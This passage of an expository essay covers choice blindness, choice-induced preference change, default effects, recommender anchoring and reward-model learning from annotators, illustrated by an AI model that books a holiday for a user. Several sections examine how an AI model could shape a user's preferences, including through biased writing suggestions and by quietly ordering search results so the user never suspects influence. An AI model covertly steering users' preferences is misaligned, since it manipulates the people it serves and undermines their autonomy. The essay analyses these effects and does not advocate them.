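The remark about the smile shows that a person can still give their original reason after the swap. Johansson and colleagues also raise the more radical possibility that people make up their reasons for ordinary choices too. The similarity between explanations of swapped and ordinary choices does not establish this, since a true account and an invented one can sound alike. In an ordinary choice, participants are holding the face they chose, so the raters could not tell whether an explanation gave the reason for the choice or only described the face in hand.

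### Jam, tea and politics

*Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010) tested choice blindness with jam and tea instead of strangers' faces, which may be unusually easy to confuse. The researchers asked 180 shoppers at a supermarket in Lund, Sweden, to compare two jams and two teas. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, with a different product on each side. After a shopper had tasted and rated a jam, the experimenter closed the jar and turned it upside down. When the shopper tasted the chosen jam again and explained the choice, they were tasting the other jam. The tea test worked the same way, except that shoppers smelled the tea.

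Shoppers noticed about 14 per cent of the swaps at once, for both jam and tea. The share rises to about a third if it includes people who said afterwards that they had noticed and people who only remarked that the second sample seemed stronger or sweeter. Even when the jams were spicy cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers noticed fewer than half of the swaps. Yet people who missed a swap, like people whose jars were not swapped, said that the two products were easy to tell apart.

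The same group later tested opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies, then used a magic trick to reverse some of their answers. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69 per cent missed at least one of two. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier.

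In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment run during a Swedish general election. They altered people's answers on issues that divided the left- and right-wing coalitions, so that the answers put them in the opposite camp. Participants caught no more than 22 per cent of the changes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found the same effect among 50 people who label AI outputs, who missed 91 per cent of swaps.

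### Whether people come to prefer what they were handed

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) tested whether accepting the wrong face affects later choices. They repeated the card trick with 40 people, then had them choose from all the pairs again without swaps. Participants picked the face they had originally chosen 93 per cent of the time after an ordinary choice, but only 57 per cent of the time after a swap.

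Ratings moved in the same direction. Just after an ordinary choice, people scored the chosen face 1.49 points above the rejected one on a ten-point scale. Just after a swap, they scored the face they had originally chosen 0.35 points below the other. At the end of the session, when they rated each face by itself, they scored the originally chosen face 1.2 points higher than the other in ordinary pairs and 0.2 points higher in swapped pairs.

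These figures include swaps that people noticed. When people missed the swap, they chose their original face again only 44 per cent of the time, so they more often picked the one they had first rejected. That figure is harder to interpret because people may miss swaps mainly when they hardly care which face they get. The 57 per cent figure doesn't have this problem. Because the experimenters decided which pairs to swap, the shift can't simply reflect tastes that people already had, an explanation that has been hard to rule out in studies of preference change after ordinary choices.

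The effect does not always appear. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) ran a computer version with 80 people. The participants accepted 77 per cent of swapped faces, but the study found no clear shift in their later choices after these simple swaps. Where preferences for faces do shift, the shift may fade. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) found a shift soon after the swap but none a week later.

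Changes in political attitudes have lasted longer. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked 140 people to rate their agreement with 12 policy statements on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. A tablet then displayed four of their answers, two of which the software had moved to the opposite side of the scale. All participants read out their positions, and half also explained them. They could press a button to change any answer, but corrected only about half of the altered ones.

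Both groups' attitudes had shifted when the researchers asked again a few minutes later, and the shift remained after about a week. The shift was considerably larger among people who had explained the altered answers. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. Giving reasons may make an opinion last because people can remember an argument and use it again, whereas few people need an argument about a stranger's face. The experiment did not follow people beyond that week, so it is unclear how long the change lasts.

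It is also unclear how much such a change affects what people do. After the altered survey in Sweden, almost half of the participants were willing to consider changing their vote, according to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*. But people who would consider a change during an experiment may not make it when they vote. A similar study in Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), found no change in voting intentions. Participants there were also less confident about the altered answers they had accepted, which suggests that they had noticed the alteration at some level.

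### Did people really miss the swaps?

The simplest alternative explanation is that people missed the swaps because they didn't much care which option they got. Shoppers were more likely to notice a jam swap if they had rated the two jams further apart, though this did not hold for tea. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands noticed about 85 per cent of swaps. In another study, people caught almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam.

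Some results do not fit this explanation. Hall and colleagues promised half of their shoppers their chosen product as a gift, expecting them to pay more attention. The gift made no difference for jam, and for tea these shoppers noticed 20 per cent of swaps, compared with 46 per cent without a gift. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* likewise reports that young people were no better at noticing swaps when the choice was more relevant to them. Still, familiarity seems to matter a great deal. We would expect the chocolate result if children have stored preferences about brands they know, and most adults have none about two unfamiliar faces.

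Poor memory could also explain many misses, since someone who has forgotten which face they chose has nothing to compare the card with. Unfamiliar black-and-white faces are easy to forget, but a shopper is much less likely to forget the taste of grapefruit within a minute. A person who forgets a choice may still have had a preference when they made it.

Politeness is harder to rule out, because objecting to a card trick means accusing a friendly researcher of cheating or doubting what one has just seen. In the supermarket study, Hall and colleagues argued that people are used to saying that a second sample tastes different. They also revealed the trick before asking shoppers directly whether they had noticed it, which should have encouraged them to say yes. Many seemed surprised. Objecting was easier still in the political study, where people only had to press a button on a tablet, but they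 let about half of the changes stand. However, the shoppers who noticed fewer tea swaps when promised a gift may have been reluctant to complain to someone who was about to give them tea.

Grassi and colleagues tested directly whether people notice swaps and keep quiet. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which swapped eight of their choices. Each swapped picture stayed on the screen for five seconds before they had to explain it, while a camera measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Participants objected to 56 per cent of the swaps. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all the pictures. They identified 83 per cent of the swaps they had not mentioned at the time, and rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped.

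The pupil measurements were consistent with this, as pupils widened more for swapped pictures than for ordinary ones, even when the participant raised no objection. Ten people never objected, but they could still identify nearly seven of the eight swaps on average. Nine of them had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Several people who objected to only some swaps had thought that they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer had made a mistake.

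Memories collected after people learn about the trick may be unreliable, because people don't like to admit that it fooled them. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, 23 per cent of participants said afterwards that they had noticed altered answers to questions about countries, but 65 per cent of those people could not say which country the altered answer concerned. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people reported 19 per cent of swaps at once and another 37 per cent only in retrospect. Some of those later reports may be hindsight. The photograph results are more convincing because people had to pick out the right pictures.

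Silent noticing was less obvious in a second experiment by Grassi and colleagues, in which 23 people chose between black-and-white faces. Participants later picked out only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not mentioned, but the faces were so forgettable that they also failed to pick out almost half of the swaps they *had* complained about. If people remember unmentioned swaps as well as mentioned ones, then after allowing for lucky guesses, they had noticed about half of the unmentioned swaps. This is a rough estimate from a small group, but it suggests that in a good deal of apparent choice blindness, people notice the swap and don't mention it.

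That fraction does not apply to the original card trick. Eight swaps in 30 choices give people more reason for suspicion than three in 15, and a computer fault is easier to believe in than a photograph changing in someone's hand. Participants in the original experiment also had a chance to pick out swapped cards, and few did. Johansson and colleagues probably overestimated how often people fail to notice, but some participants were probably fooled.

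In the photograph experiment, eight of the ten people who never objected said they had made up reasons for pictures they knew they hadn't chosen. So an explanation that fits only the wrong picture isn't proof that the speaker believes it.

### How much an accepted outcome tells us

A person who accepts a swap may still have had a real preference when they pointed at the card. They may have wanted the first face slightly more but been happy with either, or have forgotten which one they picked. They may also have noticed the swap and said nothing, or looked at the new face and changed their mind. These experiments give little support to the radical view that preferences do not exist until people choose, because the swap always comes after a choice.

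The experiments show that people's silence is weak evidence that they received what they chose. In Vogel and colleagues' study, participants could press a button to say that they preferred the other face. They pressed it 1.6 per cent of the time when they had received the face they chose, and 23 per cent when the computer had swapped it. So they accepted the right face 98.4 per cent of the time and the wrong one 77 per cent.

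Suppose for the moment that Anna is as likely to object to a wrong holiday as those participants were to object to a wrong face. Her assistant starts with an 80 per cent chance that she would choose the sea. If she keeps the booking, Bayes' rule gives:

(0.8 × 0.984) ÷ (0.8 × 0.984 + 0.2 × 0.77) ≈ 0.84

Her acceptance should therefore raise the estimate from 80 per cent to about 84, whereas an objection would lower it to about 22. Anna has more at stake in a holiday than in a stranger's face, so she may well object more often to a wrong booking, which would make her silence stronger evidence that the booking suits her. But she may also stay silent because cancelling is a nuisance, which would make it weaker evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on the difference between how often she accepts bookings that suit her and how often she accepts ones that don't, and an assistant that sees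 only her acceptances cannot work out that difference.

For a similar reason, explanations after the fact are weak evidence. If people explain a swapped choice as fluently and confidently as a real one, an assistant can't use fluency or confidence to tell the two apart. The content may sometimes help, as when someone cites a smile but the face they originally chose was solemn, but only if the listener knows what the other option was like.

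### "I booked the one you would like"

If Anna gets this message about the flat, she knows that the assistant made the booking, whereas a person holding a swapped photograph usually believes that they picked it. That belief seems important. *Vigilant conservatism* found that people who missed a swap treated their own earlier estimate like advice from somebody else, so the weight they gave it depended on whose they thought it was. Because Anna doesn't believe that she chose the flat, we can't assume that her tastes will shift as much as those of people who accepted a swapped face.

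In another way, Anna is less well placed to object than the participants, who had seen both faces and chosen one a few seconds earlier. She has made no choice and may never see the mountain cabin. If she has a stored preference, such as a dislike of sand, she will probably notice the mistake as easily as the children noticed the wrong chocolate. If she doesn't, the flat has nothing to conflict with, and she will have to stop and think to find out whether she would rather go elsewhere.

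The phrase "you would like" is also a claim about Anna herself, like the altered answers on the tablet, except that she has no earlier answer to check it against. An assistant would come much closer to a real swap if Anna had said in March that she preferred the cabin and it wrote in May, "here is the flat you picked". She might accept the flat and later remember having wanted it.

Objecting is easier for Anna in some ways, since she can cancel without accusing anyone of a trick. Grassi and colleagues suggest that people speak up when having the wrong outcome is worse for them than complaining about it. By that reasoning, Anna would refuse a holiday she dreaded but accept a slightly disappointing one to avoid rebooking.

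Even a refusal can be misleading. In another part of Vogel and colleagues' experiment, the computer pushed the cursor towards the face the participant did not want, then showed the face they did want in that place. Participants rejected that face 59 per cent of the time, apparently because the movement had felt wrong. Anna might turn down a flat she would have chosen herself, because she dislikes having the decision made for her, and her assistant would then be wrong to record that she dislikes the sea.

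If the assistant asked her what she likes about the flat, her answer would reveal little about what she wanted before the booking. She could easily mention the view and the short walk to the beach, whether or not she would have picked the flat over the cabin. Giving that answer could also make her keener on the flat, if preferences about holidays work like political opinions.

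## How choices, defaults and displayed predictions change preferences

People in the card trick believed they had picked the face they were holding, and some came to prefer it, whereas Anna knows she made no choice. If choosing a holiday makes people like it more, Anna loses that effect when the assistant books first. The booking may also affect her preference, because the flat is now what she gets if she does nothing, and she learns from the message that a system with access to her records has predicted she will like it.

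### Brehm's experiment and the flaw in it

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate household objects, choose between two of them, and then rate them again. People tended to rate the chosen object higher than before and the rejected one lower. When choosing between options changes how much a person likes them, psychologists call it choice-induced preference change.

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance explained the shift as a way to relieve discomfort. Someone who picks a toaster over a coffee maker has to live with the toaster's faults and do without the coffee maker's good points, and feels less discomfort after deciding that the toaster was better. Daryl Bem offered a less emotional explanation, that people work out what they like partly by watching what they do, much as they would work out a stranger's tastes.

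In 2010, Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the experiment, which psychologists had been repeating for half a century, would give the same result if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose Carl's liking for Greece is 70 out of 100 and his liking for Thailand is 60, and neither ever changes. Each rating he gives is randomly 5 points too high or 5 points too low. In the first round he underrates Greece and overrates Thailand, so both get 65. The experimenter wants a difficult choice and picks this pair because the ratings match.

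Carl chooses Greece, which he has liked more all along. When he rates the two countries again, each rating is as likely to be too high as too low, so on average we should expect 70 for Greece and 60 for Thailand. The experimenter would record a 5-point gain for Greece and a 5-point loss for Thailand, even though Carl's preferences haven't changed.

Chen and Risen's general argument assumes that ratings are right on average but contain some error, and that choices depend at least partly on what people like. Take a large group of people who rate item A above item B by D points. If nobody's preferences change, they argue, A's lead in the second ratings should again average D. But people who choose A probably like it more, compared with B, than people who choose B do. This gives:

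A's average second lead among those who chose A > D > A's average second lead among those who chose B

A's lead has grown among those who chose A and shrunk among those who chose B, and both changes count as shifts towards the chosen item. Researchers who average the two groups will therefore find a shift even if no one's preferences changed.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that this theorem is incorrect as stated, although part of it can be saved. One doubtful step is the claim that A's lead should average D the second time. When people rate A far above B, the gap is often partly due to chance, so it tends to shrink when they rate the items again. The problem hardly matters for pairs with equal ratings, like Carl's. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated 10,000 experiments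 in which preferences never changed, and chosen items still rose relative to rejected ones. This false effect was larger for difficult choices than for easy ones, which is the pattern dissonance theory predicts for the real effect.

Chen and Risen found a similar mistake in a study of four-year-olds. Each child chose between two of three stickers that they seemed to like equally, then chose between the rejected sticker and the third one. Only 37 per cent took the rejected sticker, and the study's researchers inferred that rejecting it had made it less attractive. But a child who picks A over B probably ranks the stickers ABC, ACB or CAB. B ranks above C in only one of these orders, so we would expect about a third of the children to pick B even if their tastes had not changed.

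### Blind choices and a computer's choices

One remedy is to measure the false effect and subtract it. Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice between the two rankings and half made it after both. The second group's rankings also shifted towards the print they later chose, though the choice couldn't have caused that shift. According to Izuma and Murayama, the students who chose between rankings showed no extra shift. In a second version, in which the choice mattered more to participants, the extra shift fell just short of statistical significance.

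Another remedy is to stop the choice from revealing anything. The flaw matters less the more random people's choices are, as *When Flexibility Is Stable* explains. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, made the choices completely random. First, 21 people rated from 1 to 6 how happy they would be to spend next year's holiday in each of 80 places. The experimenters then told them the study was about subliminal decisions. On each trial, the names of two places would supposedly flash for two milliseconds, too fast to read consciously, and participants would press a button for the one they preferred.

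In fact the screen showed only strings of symbols. After participants pressed a button to pick a side, two place names appeared, with a star above the one on that side. When they rated all the places again, they rated the starred ones slightly higher than before and the others the same. In two further experiments with 39 people, a computer chose at random and participants pressed a button to show which place it had picked. Their ratings did not change.

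This experiment comes closer to Anna's situation than any other on choice and preference, because it is about holidays and compares people who thought they had chosen with people who knew that a computer had. It suggests that Anna won't like the flat more just because her assistant selected it. However, the computer in the experiment had no information about the participants, while Anna's assistant has read her receipts. The holidays were also imaginary and the effect was small. Izuma and Murayama point out that it is significant only in a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass because it looks for a change in one direction.

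Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, contacted participants again after two and a half to three years. Nine people who had chosen for themselves still gave higher ratings to places they had picked from equally rated pairs. A computer had chosen for another nine, and its picks still made no difference to their ratings. Both groups were very small. Izuma and Murayama add that, after the delay, the study does not report a significant difference between the effect of choosing and the false effect the flaw would produce.

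The evidence for a real effect comes mainly from pooled studies. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies of 2,191 participants in total, all of which avoid the flaw. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no sign that researchers had left failed experiments unpublished. Izuma and Murayama had earlier estimated the effect at 0.26 from only four such experiments, compared with 0.61 in studies that had not dealt with the flaw. Choosing seems to change preferences, though less than psychologists used to think.

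Choosing an option doesn't always make people prefer it more. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) ran a large, preregistered experiment with real payments. Some participants first chose between a lottery and a plainly worse one, so they took the better lottery. Others chose between that same lottery and a plainly better one, so they rejected it. Everyone then chose between the original lottery and a new one that was neither plainly better nor worse. Over eight such choices, participants who had earlier taken the original lotteries picked them 6.05 times on average, and those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times.

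With 586 people in the analysis, the experiment would probably have detected even a fairly small effect. Its failure to find one counts against the idea that people automatically like whatever they have picked, at least when the options are lotteries over clear sums of money. But choosing between the sea and the mountains requires people to weigh the options and can teach them about their own tastes, and neither is true of picking the better of two such lotteries.

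### What changes while people are still deciding

If weighing the options is what changes preferences, some of the change should come before the choice. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, tested this with 178 people who rated 100 snacks and then chose between them in 50 pairs. Two of the three groups also rated both snacks on sliders while deciding. One of these groups then clicked on the snack they wanted, while in the other the snack with the higher slider rating counted as the choice.

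By the time people chose, the gap between their ratings had grown in favour of the snack they were about to pick, by 4.0 points out of 100 in the group that clicked and by 6.5 points in the group that used only sliders. When people later rated each snack on its own, only about 2 points of this increase remained. Some may have exaggerated the gap to make their choice clear, especially in the slider-only group, which had no other way to express it. That would explain some of the later decline, but not the increase that remained.

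When people's first ratings of two snacks were less than 10 points apart, they changed their minds in about a fifth of their decisions, choosing the snack they had first rated lower and rating it the higher of the two at the end. When the gap was wider, they chose faster and more confidently. Lee and Daunizeau (2020), in *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, likewise propose that these shifts in ratings help people decide, whereas in dissonance theory the shifts console people afterwards.

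Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024), in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, followed preferences over a longer series of choices. They reanalysed data from 30 people who said what they would pay, up to $3, for each of 60 snacks and then made 210 choices between pairs. People picked the snack they had priced higher only 64 per cent of the time. When the same pair came up twice, they were less likely to repeat their choice if they had made many other choices in between.

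The researchers modelled these changes by raising the value of the chosen snack by a fixed amount after each choice and lowering the value of the rejected one by the same amount. The best-fitting amount was 18 cents on average. The updated values predicted later choices better than the stated prices did, and also predicted how long people took to decide.

Chen and Risen's objection could apply here too, since the choices might only be correcting inaccurate prices. But if people's true values were fixed, the rule should work equally well with the choices in reverse order, and it worked better in the original order. The same test succeeded on a second set of data but not on a third, in which people alternated between picking the snack they liked more and the one they liked less.

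Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that someone looking at a picture of French fries may realise that they want something salty, and that saltiness then counts in their next few choices as well. On this account, preferences change because of what people notice while they deliberate, and the choice mostly reflects that change rather than adding 18 cents of value itself.

Anna would then miss whatever she might have noticed that evening in April. Comparing the sea with the mountains could have reminded her that she slept badly in the heat last summer, or that she has been missing long walks. If the flat is already booked, she has less reason to think about either. She is also spared some effort, and part of the change in her preferences that she misses might have been a temporary exaggeration that would have helped her decide. The experiments involved snacks and lasted minutes, so we can't infer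 from them how much several days' thought would change her view of a holiday. The effect probably matters little when people already know what they want. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which choosing changes preferences most often when the initial preferences are weak or uncertain.

### When doing nothing means accepting

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. The assistant changed Anna's default for the June week from no holiday booking to the seaside flat.

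Defaults can have a very strong effect on what people choose. *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* examines public drug insurance for older Americans on low incomes. For some of them, the default plan changed from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to their own decisions. An estimated 96 per cent of this group followed the new default, which also affected their use of medicines. Most had probably not compared the plans, and few could have decided that they preferred the new one.

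*Partitioning default effects* (2011) lists three explanations for why defaults work. Switching away from a default takes effort. People may also read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. And they tend to compare the alternatives with the default, so anything they would give up by switching feels like a loss. Experiments in which people chose between cheap, inefficient light bulbs and expensive, efficient ones showed that this last effect can be an important reason why defaults work.

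If Anna keeps the booking only because cancelling takes effort, her preference hasn't changed. If she takes the booking as good advice, she may change her mind for a sensible reason. Comparing every other option with the flat could also change what she wants, even though she learns nothing new, and query theory offers one explanation of how.

Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan developed the theory in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007) to explain why people ask more for a mug they own than others will pay for it. They had people list their thoughts while deciding on a price. Owners tended to start with reasons to keep the mug, while people without one tended to start with reasons to keep their money. The first reasons that come to mind make opposing ones harder to recall, so the side a person considers first tends to get more support. When the researchers had people list their thoughts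 in the opposite order, the difference in prices largely disappeared.

A default works in a similar way if it prompts people to consider it first. Anna opens the message and asks herself whether there is any reason not to keep the flat. She thinks of the view, the beach and how easy last year was. When she then considers the mountains, she can think of only one thing in their favour, although she would have thought of four if she had started there. She sincerely prefers the sea and could give good reasons for it. *Partitioning default effects* likewise found that the questions a default leads people to ask can change the preferences they form.

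Caplin and Martin, in *Defaults and Attention*, show that making a good option the default gives people a reason to accept it without paying attention. They measured attention by how long people took to decide, and confirmed that this effect was important in their experiment. As Anna's assistant gets better at guessing what she wants, it becomes more sensible for her to stop checking its choices, and she will less often form her own preferences about the things it handles.

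Researchers disagree about how large default effects usually are. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues, in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019), combined 58 studies and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, with large differences between studies. A wider review by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues in 2022 found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations across nudges of all kinds, meaning changes in how options are presented that leave people free to choose.

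Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied later that year that journals had published successful experiments more readily than failures. When they corrected for this, the average effect of all nudges fell to 0.04, close to zero. Nudges that alter the structure of a decision, such as defaults, did better than the rest, but Maier and colleagues judged the evidence for them inconclusive.

The correction doesn't mean that defaults never work. It depends on a statistical model of which results go unpublished, and it averages over very different interventions, including reminders and leaflets. Selective publication could hardly explain why 96 per cent of people stayed with a new insurance plan. But insurance plans are dull and hard to compare. Anna may well give more thought to her summer, so a default may influence her less.

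### Seeing a prediction of one's own taste

Anna's message also tells her what the assistant expects her to like. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues tested the effect of such predictions in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). They showed people the rating a recommender system had supposedly predicted they would give a television programme, let them watch it, and then asked for their own rating. The experimenters had made up some of the predictions. People who saw a falsely high prediction rated the programme higher than those who saw a falsely low one, even though they had just watched it.

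This is a form of anchoring, like the social security digits that affected what students would pay for a keyboard. But unlike the digits, a predicted rating appears to contain information, and that seemed to matter, because the effect was weaker when the researchers gave people reason to think the system was unreliable. In a further experiment with jokes, they shifted real predictions up or down by varying amounts, and people's ratings moved roughly in proportion.

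Someone who has just seen "4.5 stars" may rate a programme higher without enjoying it more, simply by using the scale more generously. In a later series of experiments with songs, Adomavicius and colleagues found that false recommendations also changed how much people would pay for a song, even after they had listened to it. That makes it less likely that people were only using the scale differently, though it doesn't show that the songs sounded better to them.

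Language models can display a prediction more persuasively, as the user's own next words. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was set to favour one side. These participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

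Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar shifts on several political and social issues in more recent experiments with 2,582 participants. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them about the bias before or after they wrote did not remove the effect. The suggestions also changed attitudes more than reading the same kind of content did, so part of the influence seems to come from writing with the assistant.

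The assistants in these experiments argued for a position rather than predicting what the writer thought. A tool like the one in Codex, which suggests the user's next request, would ideally suggest what the user was about to write anyway, so the results matter most when its suggestion is wrong or the user had not yet decided what to ask for. Pressing Tab to accept a suggestion also feels like choosing, whereas Anna has made no such choice when she opens a message about a booked flat. If the blind-choice results apply here, accepting a suggestion could change preferences in a way that a computer's choice does not.

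### Turning against the recommendation

People don't always come to prefer what a system offers them. Brehm, who had run the original free-choice experiment, proposed in 1966 that people who feel that something threatens their freedom to choose become motivated to restore it. This motivation is called reactance. One way to restore the freedom is to want the opposite of what someone is pushing.

*Reactance to Recommendations* (2004), by Gavan Fitzsimons and Donald Lehmann, reports four studies in which experts or software agents gave people advice they had not asked for. When the advice contradicted people's first impressions of the options, some deliberately went against it and chose the recommended option less often than they would have with no advice.

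Reactance and anchoring are compatible, because they tend to affect people in different positions. Viewers don't resist a false prediction about an unfamiliar programme, because they have no opinion to defend. Unwanted advice provokes people who were already leaning the other way. If Anna has been looking forward to the mountains, the booking might turn a mild preference for them into a firm one. If she has not thought about June, we would expect the booking to shift her preference towards the sea. Even then, she might cancel the flat because she resents the booking, as some participants turned down their preferred face after the computer had pushed the cursor.

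### What works without the user's knowledge

Anna can experience reactance only if she at least suspects that something is trying to influence her. An assistant could avoid it by acting unobtrusively, such as by showing her flats by the sea first whenever she searches. She also wouldn't see the message's implied recommendation or its explicit prediction, so neither could affect her.

Other effects would remain. Anna would still spend less time comparing the sea with the mountains, and might never think of the reasons that would have changed her mind. She would also see more of the sea, and people can come to like things simply because they have encountered them before. Alós-Ferrer and Granic describe this mere exposure effect as robust across many domains. The biased writing suggestions are another example, since people knew they had an assistant but mostly did not know it was steering them.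 People have to know about a default to take it as advice, but they can stay with it without knowing it exists, as some people with a new insurance plan may have done.

The effect of choosing depends on people's belief that they chose, which can be false. Participants in the blind-choice experiment had not chosen anything, but their ratings changed because they thought they had. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes a similar effect of arbitrary choices on people's liking for faces. If Anna picks the first flat in a list that her assistant has quietly arranged, she will believe the choice was entirely her own and have no reason to suspect otherwise. She may then become more attached to the flat than if the assistant had booked it openly.

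Taya and colleagues note that simply owning an object can make people value it more, which would explain why visitors to the sports-card show kept their souvenirs. The owner doesn't need to have chosen the object or to have any belief about who did. Anna could therefore become attached to the flat just because she now thinks of it as hers, even though she knows the assistant booked it.

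## Learning preferences from behaviour

Anna's assistant can't observe her preference directly. It has receipts, clicks and cancellations, and its developers need a rule for inferring what she wants from them. Economists and machine-learning researchers came to this problem separately, but according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), both usually assume that the people they observe are rational "experts".

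### From choices to numbers

If Anna always picked the option she liked best, one summer in the mountains would refute the theory that she prefers the sea. Most models therefore let people choose the worse option sometimes, and less often the worse it is. The usual version in AI research is the Boltzmann choice rule, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain and criticise:

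P(c) = exp(β × U(c)) ÷ Σₖ exp(β × U(k))

P(c) is the probability that a person chooses option c. U(c) is the option's utility, a number measuring how much the person wants it, averaged over the possible outcomes if these are uncertain. Here exp is the exponential function, and the sum Σₖ runs over every available option k so that the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the option with the highest utility.

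Suppose the sea is worth 3 to Anna, the mountains are worth 2, and β is 1. The probability that she chooses the sea is exp(3) ÷ (exp(3) + exp(2)), or about 73 per cent. If β were 3, it would be 95 per cent.

With two options, only the difference between the utilities matters. This case is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. Developers use it to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators, the people who label the training data, see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model, which is a model trained on these comparisons, then learns to score answers so that:

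P(annotator prefers w to l) = σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

Here x is the prompt, w and l are the two answers, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)) turns any difference in scores into a probability. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible by reducing a penalty, −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)), where w is now the answer the annotator picked. The penalty is 0.13 if the picked answer scores 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

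The same method could have produced the assistant's 80 per cent. If Anna chose the sea over the mountains in four of five summers and β is 1, the best-fitting difference in utility is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39, which gives the sea a probability of 80 per cent. A difference of 0.139 with a β of 10 fits the receipts equally well, so they can't show whether Anna likes the sea much more and chooses carelessly, or likes it slightly more and chooses carefully.

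### What the model takes for granted

This calculation assumes that Anna's utility for each holiday stays the same every summer and doesn't depend on how someone asks about it. It also assumes that her errors are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more likely, and that the observer knows which options she had.

Preference reversals violate the assumption of fixed utility. Ben chooses the safe bet but puts a higher price on the long shot, and no fixed pair of utilities makes both responses likely. A modeller could keep the utilities fixed by treating his price as an error, but then the errors would not be independent, because most people err in the same direction.

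The gambling experiments satisfied the assumption of known options because the experimenters showed people both bets. Anna's receipts don't satisfy it, because they list the flats she rented but not what she turned down. In the summer when her sister had already picked the town, she may not have turned anything down. A model that assumes the mountains were available that year would wrongly count her rental as a choice of the town over the mountains.

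More data can fix some of these problems but not others. Suppose the long shot is really worth $4 to Ben, that pricing it adds $3.50 to whatever he answers, and that his answers also vary at random by about $2:

answer = true value + effect of the method + random error

The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. The average of four prices will typically be within about $1 of $7.50, and the average of 400 within about 10 cents. More prices therefore make the observer more confident of a figure that is $3.50 too high. Combining prices with choices doesn't correct this error either, unless the observer knows how far off each method is.

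### Annotators who disagree with themselves

The method of asking also matters when people judge AI outputs. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared scores from 1 to 7 for individual chatbot answers with separate, direct comparisons between the same answers. In 500 human comparisons, the two methods disagreed about 59 per cent of the time. Most of these disagreements were ties under one method but not the other, which is little cause for concern. The two methods favoured opposite answers in 14 per cent of all comparisons, or about a third of those in which both produced a winner. Some of these reversals may only reflect differences between annotators, who often disagreed even when using the same method.

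The choice of method also affected which chatbot looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 candidate answers. When human judges compared answers directly, the model trained on comparisons raised the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When the judges gave scores, the model trained on comparisons raised it by 4.3 points and the one trained on scores by 5. A developer who trains and tests with the same method could easily mistake an effect of the method for an improvement in the chatbot.

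*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines 44 cases from a public dataset in which an annotator rated the same exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave "Hello" and the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that there was probably no preference to measure in 57 per cent of these cases, and that annotators had constructed a preference on the spot in another 32 per cent. For example, an evasive answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model might seem balanced one day and unhelpful the next.

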